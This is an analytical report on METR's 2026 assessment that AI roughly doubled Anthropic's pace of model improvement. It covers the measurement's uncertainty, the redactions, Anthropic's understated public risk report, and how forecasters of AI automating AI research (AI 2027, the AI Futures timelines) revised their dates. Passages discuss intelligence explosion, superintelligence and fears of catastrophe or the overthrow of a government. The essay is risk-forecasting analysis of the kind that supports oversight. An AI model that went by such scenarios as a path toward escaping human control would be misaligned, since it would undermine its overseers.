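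| Will a bottleneck prevent further acceleration? | Anthropic's own analyses, and its forecasts for a future model | METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but was not confident |

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share at all. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often, collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work. METR believes nobody at the company knows more than they do about measuring how much AI speeds up research. Their help let METR learn a lot in eleven weeks, but it also meant METR partly relied on Anthropic's experts to explain Anthropic's data.

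METR's answer about bottlenecks is its least certain. It considered limits on algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and its view changed several times as it got more detailed information. As thezvi points out, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't follow those changes.

### From index scores to a doubled pace

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compares how many points a year Anthropic's models gained before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

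In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum commenter dprkay (2026) puts the later trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. At that earlier rate, the past year's gain would have taken about 23 months, with a range of 18 to 34 months based on METR's interval.

METR's overall judgement is slightly vaguer than this measurement. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This wider range reflects the team's opinion after seeing all the evidence rather than a confidence interval, and the team did not fully agree.

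News reports often dropped the qualifications. For example, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR instead compared Anthropic's pace with the average over 19 months. The comparison also covers only tasks with a clear goal, and METR is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader, vaguer work.

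METR gives reasons why the estimate could be too high or too low. AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, which may make progress look faster than it is. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration that followed. If a more normal rate for those years were 18 points a year, for example, 29 points would be an acceleration of only 1.6 times. The estimate could instead be too low, because METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

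The AECI trend can't be reliably converted into a doubling time for METR's time horizon. At Epoch AI's rough ratio of 5 index points per doubling, 29 points a year would mean a doubling every 63 days, but the ratio comes from older models and from Epoch AI's index, whose scale may not match Anthropic's. METR's finding shouldn't be quoted as a 63-day doubling time, which nobody has measured.

### The effect of unreleased models

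Before METR published, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document that accompanied the model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express lists three of these as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, August to September, and September to October respectively.

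The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's interval. The unreleased models are more useful for deciding between two explanations of the same scores. Anthropic may have started improving its models faster, or it may have made one large jump with Claude Mythos Preview and then returned to the old rate.

Telling a one-time jump in scores from a lasting increase in pace requires models from the months after the jump, and the newest of these were available only inside Anthropic. Suppose that scores rise by 15 points a year, and that halfway through the year one model scores 14 points above the trend. If the old rate then resumes, the total gain for the year is 29 points, the same as if the pace had nearly doubled from the start. But in the six months after the jump, scores would rise by about 7 points at the old rate and about 14 at the faster one.

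METR's data are evidence against a jump with no later acceleration, but are consistent with a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. dprkay, who had suspected this combination from the start, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart to test it. The results are shown below with the other estimates.

| How the trend is drawn | Later pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate for the Haiku 5.5 card | 1.7 times |
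| METR, with newer unreleased models and no jump | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos and no Sonnet models | 1.63 times |
| dprkay, with the faster pace starting ten weeks after the jump | 1.69 times |

The ten-week delay allows for the time researchers need to learn to use a better model and to train the next one with its help. Both of dprkay's figures are inside METR's interval, so the choice between them has less effect on the estimated size of the acceleration than on how it developed over time. dprkay concludes that METR is probably right that the pace is now roughly twice the old one, but that it was nearer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. That seems a reasonable reading of a chart with so few points, though dprkay had only the published scores and could not see what METR saw.

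dprkay also points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 appear on the chart at the same dates as public models, and suspects that they are different versions of those models. The scores in each pair are 1.6 to 1.7 points apart, which at 29 points a year is about three weeks of progress. These two models therefore do not reveal a large hidden lead. The comparison does not cover Model 4, which dprkay describes as scoring very well.

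### One company or the whole industry?

METR's result is about Anthropic, and the industry as a whole looks different. The best scores on Epoch AI's index, which covers only public models, showed no clear second acceleration up to September 2026.

The blogger nostalgebraist tries to reconcile the two trends in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Most of the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose rate of improvement roughly doubled when it began training models to reason, putting it ahead of everyone else. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but their rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up. Each company has therefore sped up once, rather than the frontier speeding up twice, which would have made progress four times as fast as it was before 2024.

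Based on this pattern, nostalgebraist suggests that the acceleration at Anthropic may simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, arriving a year later than it did at OpenAI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 to AI doing research, because agents were not good enough at the time. A company's rate of improvement can evidently double, and stay higher, without much help from AI.

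This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation, and METR accepts part of it. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and it lists Anthropic's slow early growth as a reason its estimate might be too high. But it believes AI's contribution has grown since then and now accounts for most of the acceleration.

### Why METR thinks AI is responsible

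METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more and more compute both before and after October 2025, but this could explain faster progress only if compute had started growing faster too, and METR's data on training runs showed that it had not.

Compute may still be part of the explanation. dprkay suggests that Anthropic may have trained Mythos with about as much compute as the long-run trend predicts, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 with much less. Mythos would then look like a jump compared with those models, even though growth in compute had not sped up.

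With compute excluded, the main remaining possible causes of the acceleration are more or better researchers, better data, new techniques and AI itself. METR looked at staff numbers and which people had contributed to Anthropic's progress, and found that the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. In its summary, METR attributes "a majority" of today's acceleration to AI. Infobae reports that the assessment put AI's share at about 80%, an estimate METR considers very uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, all the other causes together would have raised it to only about 1.2 times.

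The published evidence for this share is thin. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the full version. Some of the published interviews also point to other causes. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes, by dprkay's count, one names hiring as the biggest factor and another places it among the top two. A third prefers an explanation that doesn't involve AI, which is redacted.

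Hiring alone is unlikely to explain a doubling of the pace. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by 1.5 to 2 times a year, but as with compute, the pace would rise only if that growth were faster than before. A new training method could explain the doubling, but the redactions make this hard for an outsider to assess. The public evidence that Anthropic sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence that AI caused most of the speedup.

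Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. A large acceleration evidently doesn't require an AI that can run a research project alone, an ability that a very long time horizon might suggest.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of how much AI helped them. In informal internal Slack polls, those who used the company's most capable unreleased model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

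METR called the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae. People put little effort into their answers, and one employee's gain does not translate directly into faster progress for the company. The developers in METR's 2025 trial had also greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

METR had also surveyed people about the value of their work, which should rise less than their speed if they use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In the results, which METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR had some doubts about even the value estimates, partly because its own staff gave lower ones.

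A twelvefold gain for researchers and a twofold gain for the company could still both be true. Cotra shows how with a simple model. She treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. Because the two are multiplied, their growth rates add up. If compute grows at rate c and efficiency at rate s, the overall rate is c + s. Doubling that rate without faster growth in compute means that efficiency has to grow at

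2(c + s) − c = c + 2s

which is 2 + c/s times its old rate. If compute and efficiency used to contribute equally, efficiency has to improve three times as fast. If efficiency used to contribute twice as much as compute, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so speeding up their work doesn't speed up discoveries by the same factor. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, which means the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making efficiency improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast would then take about 6 to 9 times as much labour. She uses a broader range of 4 to 9 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain. She then raises the figure to around 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

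That is surprisingly close to 12, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The model's result depends heavily on the weight given to labour relative to experiments, which nobody knows well. For efficiency to improve 2.5 times as fast, researchers would need to be only 3.7 times as productive if labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, but 21 times as productive if it had a weight of 0.3. Cotra's model shows that the employees' answers are not absurd, but it does not confirm them.

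### How much did outsiders already know?

Much of the evidence for an acceleration at Anthropic was public before METR's assessment. Anthropic had published its own figure of 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 card, and nostalgebraist points out that the change in late 2025 is visible in Epoch AI's ordinary index. But data from the public models alone could not rule out a single jump at Mythos.

Anthropic had also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a July note, Kwa (2026) used this figure to estimate how much more effective coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers. Coding is only part of their job, so their research output need not have grown eightfold, but in every economic model he tried, their effectiveness more than doubled. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, so the estimate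 is too high if agents write longer or worse code. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

Revenue is a less direct sign. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised 8 times in early 2026. Todd explains that this acceleration largely reflects Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times, so the total's growth rate would have risen even if neither company had sped up.

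Outsiders also can't tell whether the rise in AECI came with a similar rise in the length of real research tasks that Anthropic's agents can complete. OpenAI has published how often its agents succeed at research tasks of different lengths, but Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data of similar detail and quality.

Deep access gave METR the scores of the newest models and the evidence about compute. It also let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately.

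### The August risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain why it considers its models safe enough. One section covers the danger that AI could automate research and development, including AI research. METR has reviewed that section twice and had much more information the second time.

The first review, in May 2026, examined the February report, whose argument covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument addressed only full automation, since AI could make research much faster long before it could replace the researchers.

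The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out alongside the November assessment. METR read both the public report of August 2026 and a private version. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

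*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of the report gave different impressions of the acceleration. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the acceleration plausibly did exceed a factor of two overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

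The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific meaning, since the interval around METR's own estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It matters because Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, uses a factor of two in one of its thresholds. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July, Anthropic meets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" if capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In a filing before selling shares to the public, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings as showing that it already has.

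A public statement of "not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore a defensible report of Anthropic's central estimate. But it left out what readers would most want to know, that the estimate was close to the threshold and that the company thought it might have crossed it. METR could point this out only because it had access to the private version.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR could also publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. These terms gave METR more freedom than its agreement with OpenAI for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a year earlier.

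Under the new terms, METR could publish its conclusions more freely than its evidence. METR says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and it provides a table of what it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. METR accepts that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

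Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would expose commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

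His second reason is partly convincing, because if a particular technique is behind the acceleration, describing it could spread it. But that justifies hiding the technique more than hiding how METR divided the credit between AI and everything else, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material is of each kind. The commercial reason also gives a company grounds to remove almost anything interesting. Brinsa objects that the public "got the verdict without the evidence". thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there was no other way to get the assessment published. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

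METR's independence matters more when nobody else can check its work. METR needed Anthropic's invitation for this investigation, and Anthropic can decide whether to invite it again. It is hard to say which way that pressure would push the result. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for AI companies to slow down, and a finding that Anthropic had understated its own acceleration was awkward for the company. METR published that finding anyway, which is the best public evidence that it was not simply trying to please Anthropic.

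McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy. Anthropic has also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. McCandlish says this is separate from METR's investigation, which began earlier, but he thinks the investigation shows why it is a good idea. Evaluators with continuing access could check whether later models stay on the steeper line, which would show whether Anthropic's pace has changed for good. If the same redaction terms apply to them, the public will again get the answers without most of the evidence.

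## How far did the trend change forecasts of advanced AI?

The time horizon trend became a regular input for a small group of people who forecast when AI will automate AI research. In early 2026 it helped bring their dates forward by about a year and a half. Corrections and new assumptions elsewhere in their models changed the dates more than the trend did, and so did METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. There is little sign that the trend influenced larger panels of forecasters.

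### From a time horizon to a date

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about one hour. Reaching a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, would take 7.4 more doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, METR's figure for the years since 2019, AI would get there in mid-2029. If each takes four months, which is close to the rate since 2023, it would get there in August 2027.

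Early results favoured the faster rate. By February 2026, the time horizon would have reached a little over three hours if it had doubled every seven months, and eight hours if it had doubled every four. METR's very uncertain estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 12 hours.

Forecasts of when AI will do long tasks reliably have to start from a shorter time horizon. At an 80% success rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was only 15 minutes, two doublings short of an hour. Starting from 15 minutes moves the projected dates for a one-month time horizon to August 2030 and April 2028.

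All of these dates are for reaching a certain score on tasks like METR's. To predict when AI will automate AI research, a forecaster also has to judge what time horizon that would require, whether the doublings will speed up, and how much harder real work is than the tests.

### What the trend leaves open

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) had to make all three decisions in *Timelines Forecast*, which they wrote to accompany the scenario AI 2027. The forecast predicts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system for every human research engineer, using 5% of its computing power.

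One of their two methods extends METR's trend directly, starting from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and doubling it every 4.5 months. They chose that doubling time by weighing METR's estimate of seven months since 2019 against shorter, less certain estimates, including 3.5 months since 2024.

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed widely about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of work. Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. If the time horizon doubled every 4.5 months, it would take more than five years to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end.

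Lifland's figure is so high partly because he allowed for the difference between tests and jobs. He thought a time horizon of six months would be enough if the tasks were real work and the human times came from the best people. On tasks like METR's, timed the way METR times them, he thought the horizon would need to be ten years. This twentyfold allowance adds 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months. It looks reasonable, since Naam later calculated a 33-fold gap between benchmarks and research tasks at OpenAI.

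Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50% time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicts horizons closer to hours or days. AI could therefore reach Lifland's ten-year horizon on one kind of programming and still be unable to do a researcher's job.

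Finally, Lifland and Jurkovic had to judge whether doublings would speed up. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic gave similar odds. The table applies each pattern to their central estimates and leaves out smaller adjustments for cost, speed and unreleased models.

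| Each doubling takes | Date if the requirement is 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Date if the requirement is 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | August 2027 | March 2028 |
| The same time | November 2028 | April 2031 |
| 10% more time than the last | February 2031 | early 2039 |

If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9), or 45 months. The time horizon would therefore become infinite in November 2028, and anyone who accepts this pattern must expect a superhuman coder by then, whatever time horizon they think it requires.

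Lifland's forecast took its starting point and initial pace from METR's trend. If the doubling time stayed constant, his numbers would lead to 2031, but his median from this method was 2027. Combining median estimates doesn't give the exact median of the forecast, but most of the difference must come from the chance that doubling times would shrink and from the assumption that AI would speed up AI research along the way.

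Their second method also uses the trend, though less directly. It predicts when AI will match the best human experts on METR's RE-Bench tasks, then adds time for each remaining gap between those tasks and real engineering. Time horizon is one of these gaps, and it accounts for about half of Jurkovic's added time, 42% of Lifland's, and only 17% for two professional forecasters from FutureSearch. The FutureSearch forecasters thought AI would take longer to learn to work without automatic feedback.

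After the forecasters allowed for everything the two methods left out, Lifland's median was 2030, Jurkovic's 2028 and FutureSearch's 2033. All three dates are later than those Lifland and Jurkovic got by extending METR's trend.

### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a story in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. They published it on 3 April 2025, about two weeks after METR announced the time horizon, but they have said in forum discussions that they had formed their views and nearly finished the text before they saw METR's chart.

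Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion (AI improving AI faster and faster) moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. They kept 2027, although it was no longer his median, because he still considered it the single most likely year. A forecaster can hold both views because the later years can be more likely in total than 2027 and the years before it. The team added a note explaining this in November 2025 to correct misunderstandings.

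METR's trend therefore helped to justify the scenario's dates but did not cause them, and its influence on the group came later. Kokotajlo said that spring that if growth in time horizons was already speeding up, this would become clear over the summer and he would move his own dates earlier. The group, called the AI Futures Project, also defended its use of the chart on its new blog. *Beyond The Last Horizon* responds to the accusation that the group relies too heavily on extending lines on graphs by conceding that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start".

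### titotal's criticism

In June 2025, a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of Lifland and Jurkovic's model. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts some of the criticisms and disputes most of the others.

titotal had found an error in the code that estimates how much AI speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives. Suppose AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end. The authors meant the multiplier to be about 1.9 at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.1. Simulated progress at that point was over 60% too fast, and fixing the error alone moved the median nine months later.

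Other changes had a larger combined effect. Some came from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, whom the forecasters paid $500 each, and a few came from the forecasters themselves. Together, these changes moved the median under Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters reasonably call such revisions normal in a young field, but the published median was still off by more than two years for reasons unrelated to METR's data.

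titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced the past, and it did so badly. The authors blame mostly the same error. With the error fixed, the version with shrinking doubling times fits past time horizons much better and the steady version fits them worse. They admit that the good fit is luck, since they had not checked it before publishing.

The main disagreement is about how much weight the model should give those shrinking doubling times. titotal thought it gave them too much, while the forecasters who built it now think that 45% was too little. They point out that a time horizon compares AI with people. An AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. They also expect long tasks to have more in common with each other than short ones do. Someone who can manage a thousand-year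 project probably has most of the skills for a two-thousand-year one, whereas going from a one-minute task to a two-minute one may require new skills.

If such an AI ever arrives, growth must speed up at some point before then, as the argument from infinity concludes. But the early dates also depend on the speed-up beginning at time horizons of minutes or hours and on each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and the argument doesn't establish either. METR's values for 2025 gave no sign that doublings were still getting shorter.

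titotal's broader objection was that nobody should make life decisions on the basis of a model with so little theory or evidence behind it. Many different curves fit METR's data, and titotal preferred plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The authors agree about the curves and about robust plans. But they reply that nobody can avoid guessing. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is betting on how long legal careers will last, whether or not they put a number on it. This is a good reason to state a probability. It is a weaker reason to attach a precise median to one, because readers tend to remember the date and forget the interval, which for Lifland's original version ran from 2025 to 2039.

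### The trend at its most influential

By the end of 2025, the group had replaced the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", a less demanding milestone at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Much of the change again came from an assumption outside METR's data, in this case a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point.

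The trend had its clearest effect in April 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Most of the listed reasons concern time horizons:

- The group switched to TH1.1, on which the trend is steeper.
- It added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
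- Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A simple calculation suggests that the steeper trend accounts for about three quarters of the change in Kokotajlo's date. If the 80% time horizon starts at one hour, it takes 12.6 doublings to reach three working years (6,000 hours). That is 69 months at the old doubling time and 50 at the new one. Reducing the requirement to one working year removes another six months. The total change was smaller in the group's model, about a year and a half, because AI speeds up its own development there and the later doublings pass quickly under either trend.

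Even then, the group cited other evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. The group estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in AI 2027. Researchers the group respects at AI companies kept predicting that research would be automated even sooner. But the group still considered METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI would automate coding.

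Four months later, the same forecasters were looking for alternatives to time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that relying on them has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how much the doublings will speed up. Lifland and Jurkovic had disagreed on the same questions in 2025, and new models on METR's chart had not settled them.

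The August update adds two other methods, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. The group prefers the second. It subtracts one from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and estimates how long the remainder takes to double. Suppose engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, and a company would rather lose the engineers than the AI once they work nine times as fast. The remainder then has to double four times, from 0.5 to 8. This method avoids guessing a required time horizon, but it depends on measuring the speed-up well, and METR's 2025 trial had found that developers misjudged whether AI was helping them at all. The new methods made the group's dates only slightly earlier.

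### Forecasts that the trend hardly moved

Greenblatt moved his forecasts to later dates after GPT-5's release in August 2025. He accepted that the year's results gave more reason to trust METR's trend, which might raise the chance of full automation of AI research by 2033. But he was more influenced by the lack of the very fast progress he had thought possible. An 80% time horizon of one month by the start of 2028 now seemed unlikely to him. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, so the horizon would have to double 8.6 times, or once every 3.3 months. He concluded that full automation before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough that made progress faster than the trend.

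Official and press sources mostly use the trend to describe AI, rather than to predict when advanced AI will arrive. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) summarises an early update, issued in October 2025, to the International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. It cites a finding that the 50% time horizon for software and research tasks rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August, which means it doubled at least every four and a half months. The summary presents this alongside exam-style benchmarks as one sign of rapid progress, then warns that real problems are more complex than test questions. It draws no conclusions about dates, though policymakers may well have drawn some from such passages.

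Larger groups of forecasters did not respond to the trend by predicting earlier dates. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, for the first "weakly general AI" moved later, to August 2028. Over the same period, the best time horizon on METR's chart rose more than fourfold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey of its expert panel, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Both figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

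These results are weaker evidence against the trend's influence than they look, because the forecast questions aren't about task length. The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Someone could expect AI to complete month-long software tasks in 2027 and still doubt that it will match the best lawyers, managers and therapists for decades. The Metaculus question depends on one system passing a fixed set of tests, and success on long programming projects is little evidence that a system could pass them. Still, if many of these forecasters had come to believe that automated research was near and would quickly lead to the other capabilities, their medians should have moved to earlier dates. Both sets of forecasts also came before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so they can't show how people outside the AI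 safety field reacted to it.

### After the Anthropic assessment

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. An AI company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%. METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the update.

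The group changed their minds because of an estimate that AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The estimate follows from METR's figures, which put Anthropic's pace at about 1.9 times the old one and AI's share of the increase at perhaps 80% (80% of 0.9 is about 0.7). In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. The group estimated that this speedup put the real world five months ahead of AI 2027.

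Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
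| Keep only the simulations in which AI's help makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |

None of the simple extrapolations uses METR's time horizon, which the group had relied on seven months earlier as the best single piece of evidence.

Research taste, in the first row, is the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. That extrapolation reaches its early date without assuming any further acceleration, but it does assume that research taste improves as fast as capabilities that are easier to measure. METR's tests later that month give some reason to doubt this, since staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

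The February 2027 date needs the most caution. The group's model generates thousands of possible futures, and the group discarded those that did not match METR's estimate. Under Kokotajlo's assumptions, fewer than one in 25 remained, and these were the futures in which AI does the most to speed up its own development. When the group also required that AI sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because AI improved too steeply in many of the remaining futures to fit both numbers.

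A result with a prior probability under 4% is also a reason to doubt the measurement. At the low end of METR's range, the pace is only 1.3 times the old one. If AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, its contribution would be 1.24 times, which is much less surprising. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one but AI accounts for only half of the increase, its contribution is 1.45 times. A forecaster who had considered 1.7 so unlikely should probably settle on a lower figure, even after seeing METR's estimate. The paper discusses why its model failed to predict the result, but it calls that analysis highly preliminary and reaches no firm conclusion.

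Other people close to the field were at least as alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes METR's assessment as the most influential new evidence behind a sudden change of tone. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. The article calls the six-month fear an outlier and says that most people, even in this small circle, think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

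Sceptics concentrated on Anthropic's redactions. One who doubts that an intelligence explosion is coming wrote that the published assessment "is missing too much". Cotra, who drew very different conclusions from the public record, also thought that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the direction of the new forecasts but thinks some people have gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He also asks why anyone needed METR to tell them about the acceleration, which Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing for months. He thinks many forecasters were correcting their earlier failure to listen.

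He has a point, since Anthropic had already published its own estimate of the acceleration. But a company about to sell shares has reasons to describe its progress as fast, so an outside organisation that had seen the internal data was a better source. METR also estimated how much of the acceleration AI had caused, which matters most for predicting what happens next.

### Earlier dates or an intelligence explosion?

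Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's evidence strongly supports the conclusion that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than people had thought, because AI is already better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He thinks the evidence only moderately supports the further conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Many reactions treated these two conclusions as one.

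Suppose a company automates all of its research and its AI then doubles in ability in six months. Progress accelerates if the better AI achieves the next doubling in five months and the one after that in four. But if the remaining ideas are so hard to find that the next doubling takes seven months, progress slows, even though no human does any of the work.

Davidson asks whether this loop is strong enough to accelerate without more computing power, and divides it into three steps:

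- **From better models to more research labour.** A moderate rise in scores on the ECI recently produced a large rise in useful labour. Davidson now thinks this step is much stronger than he did before.
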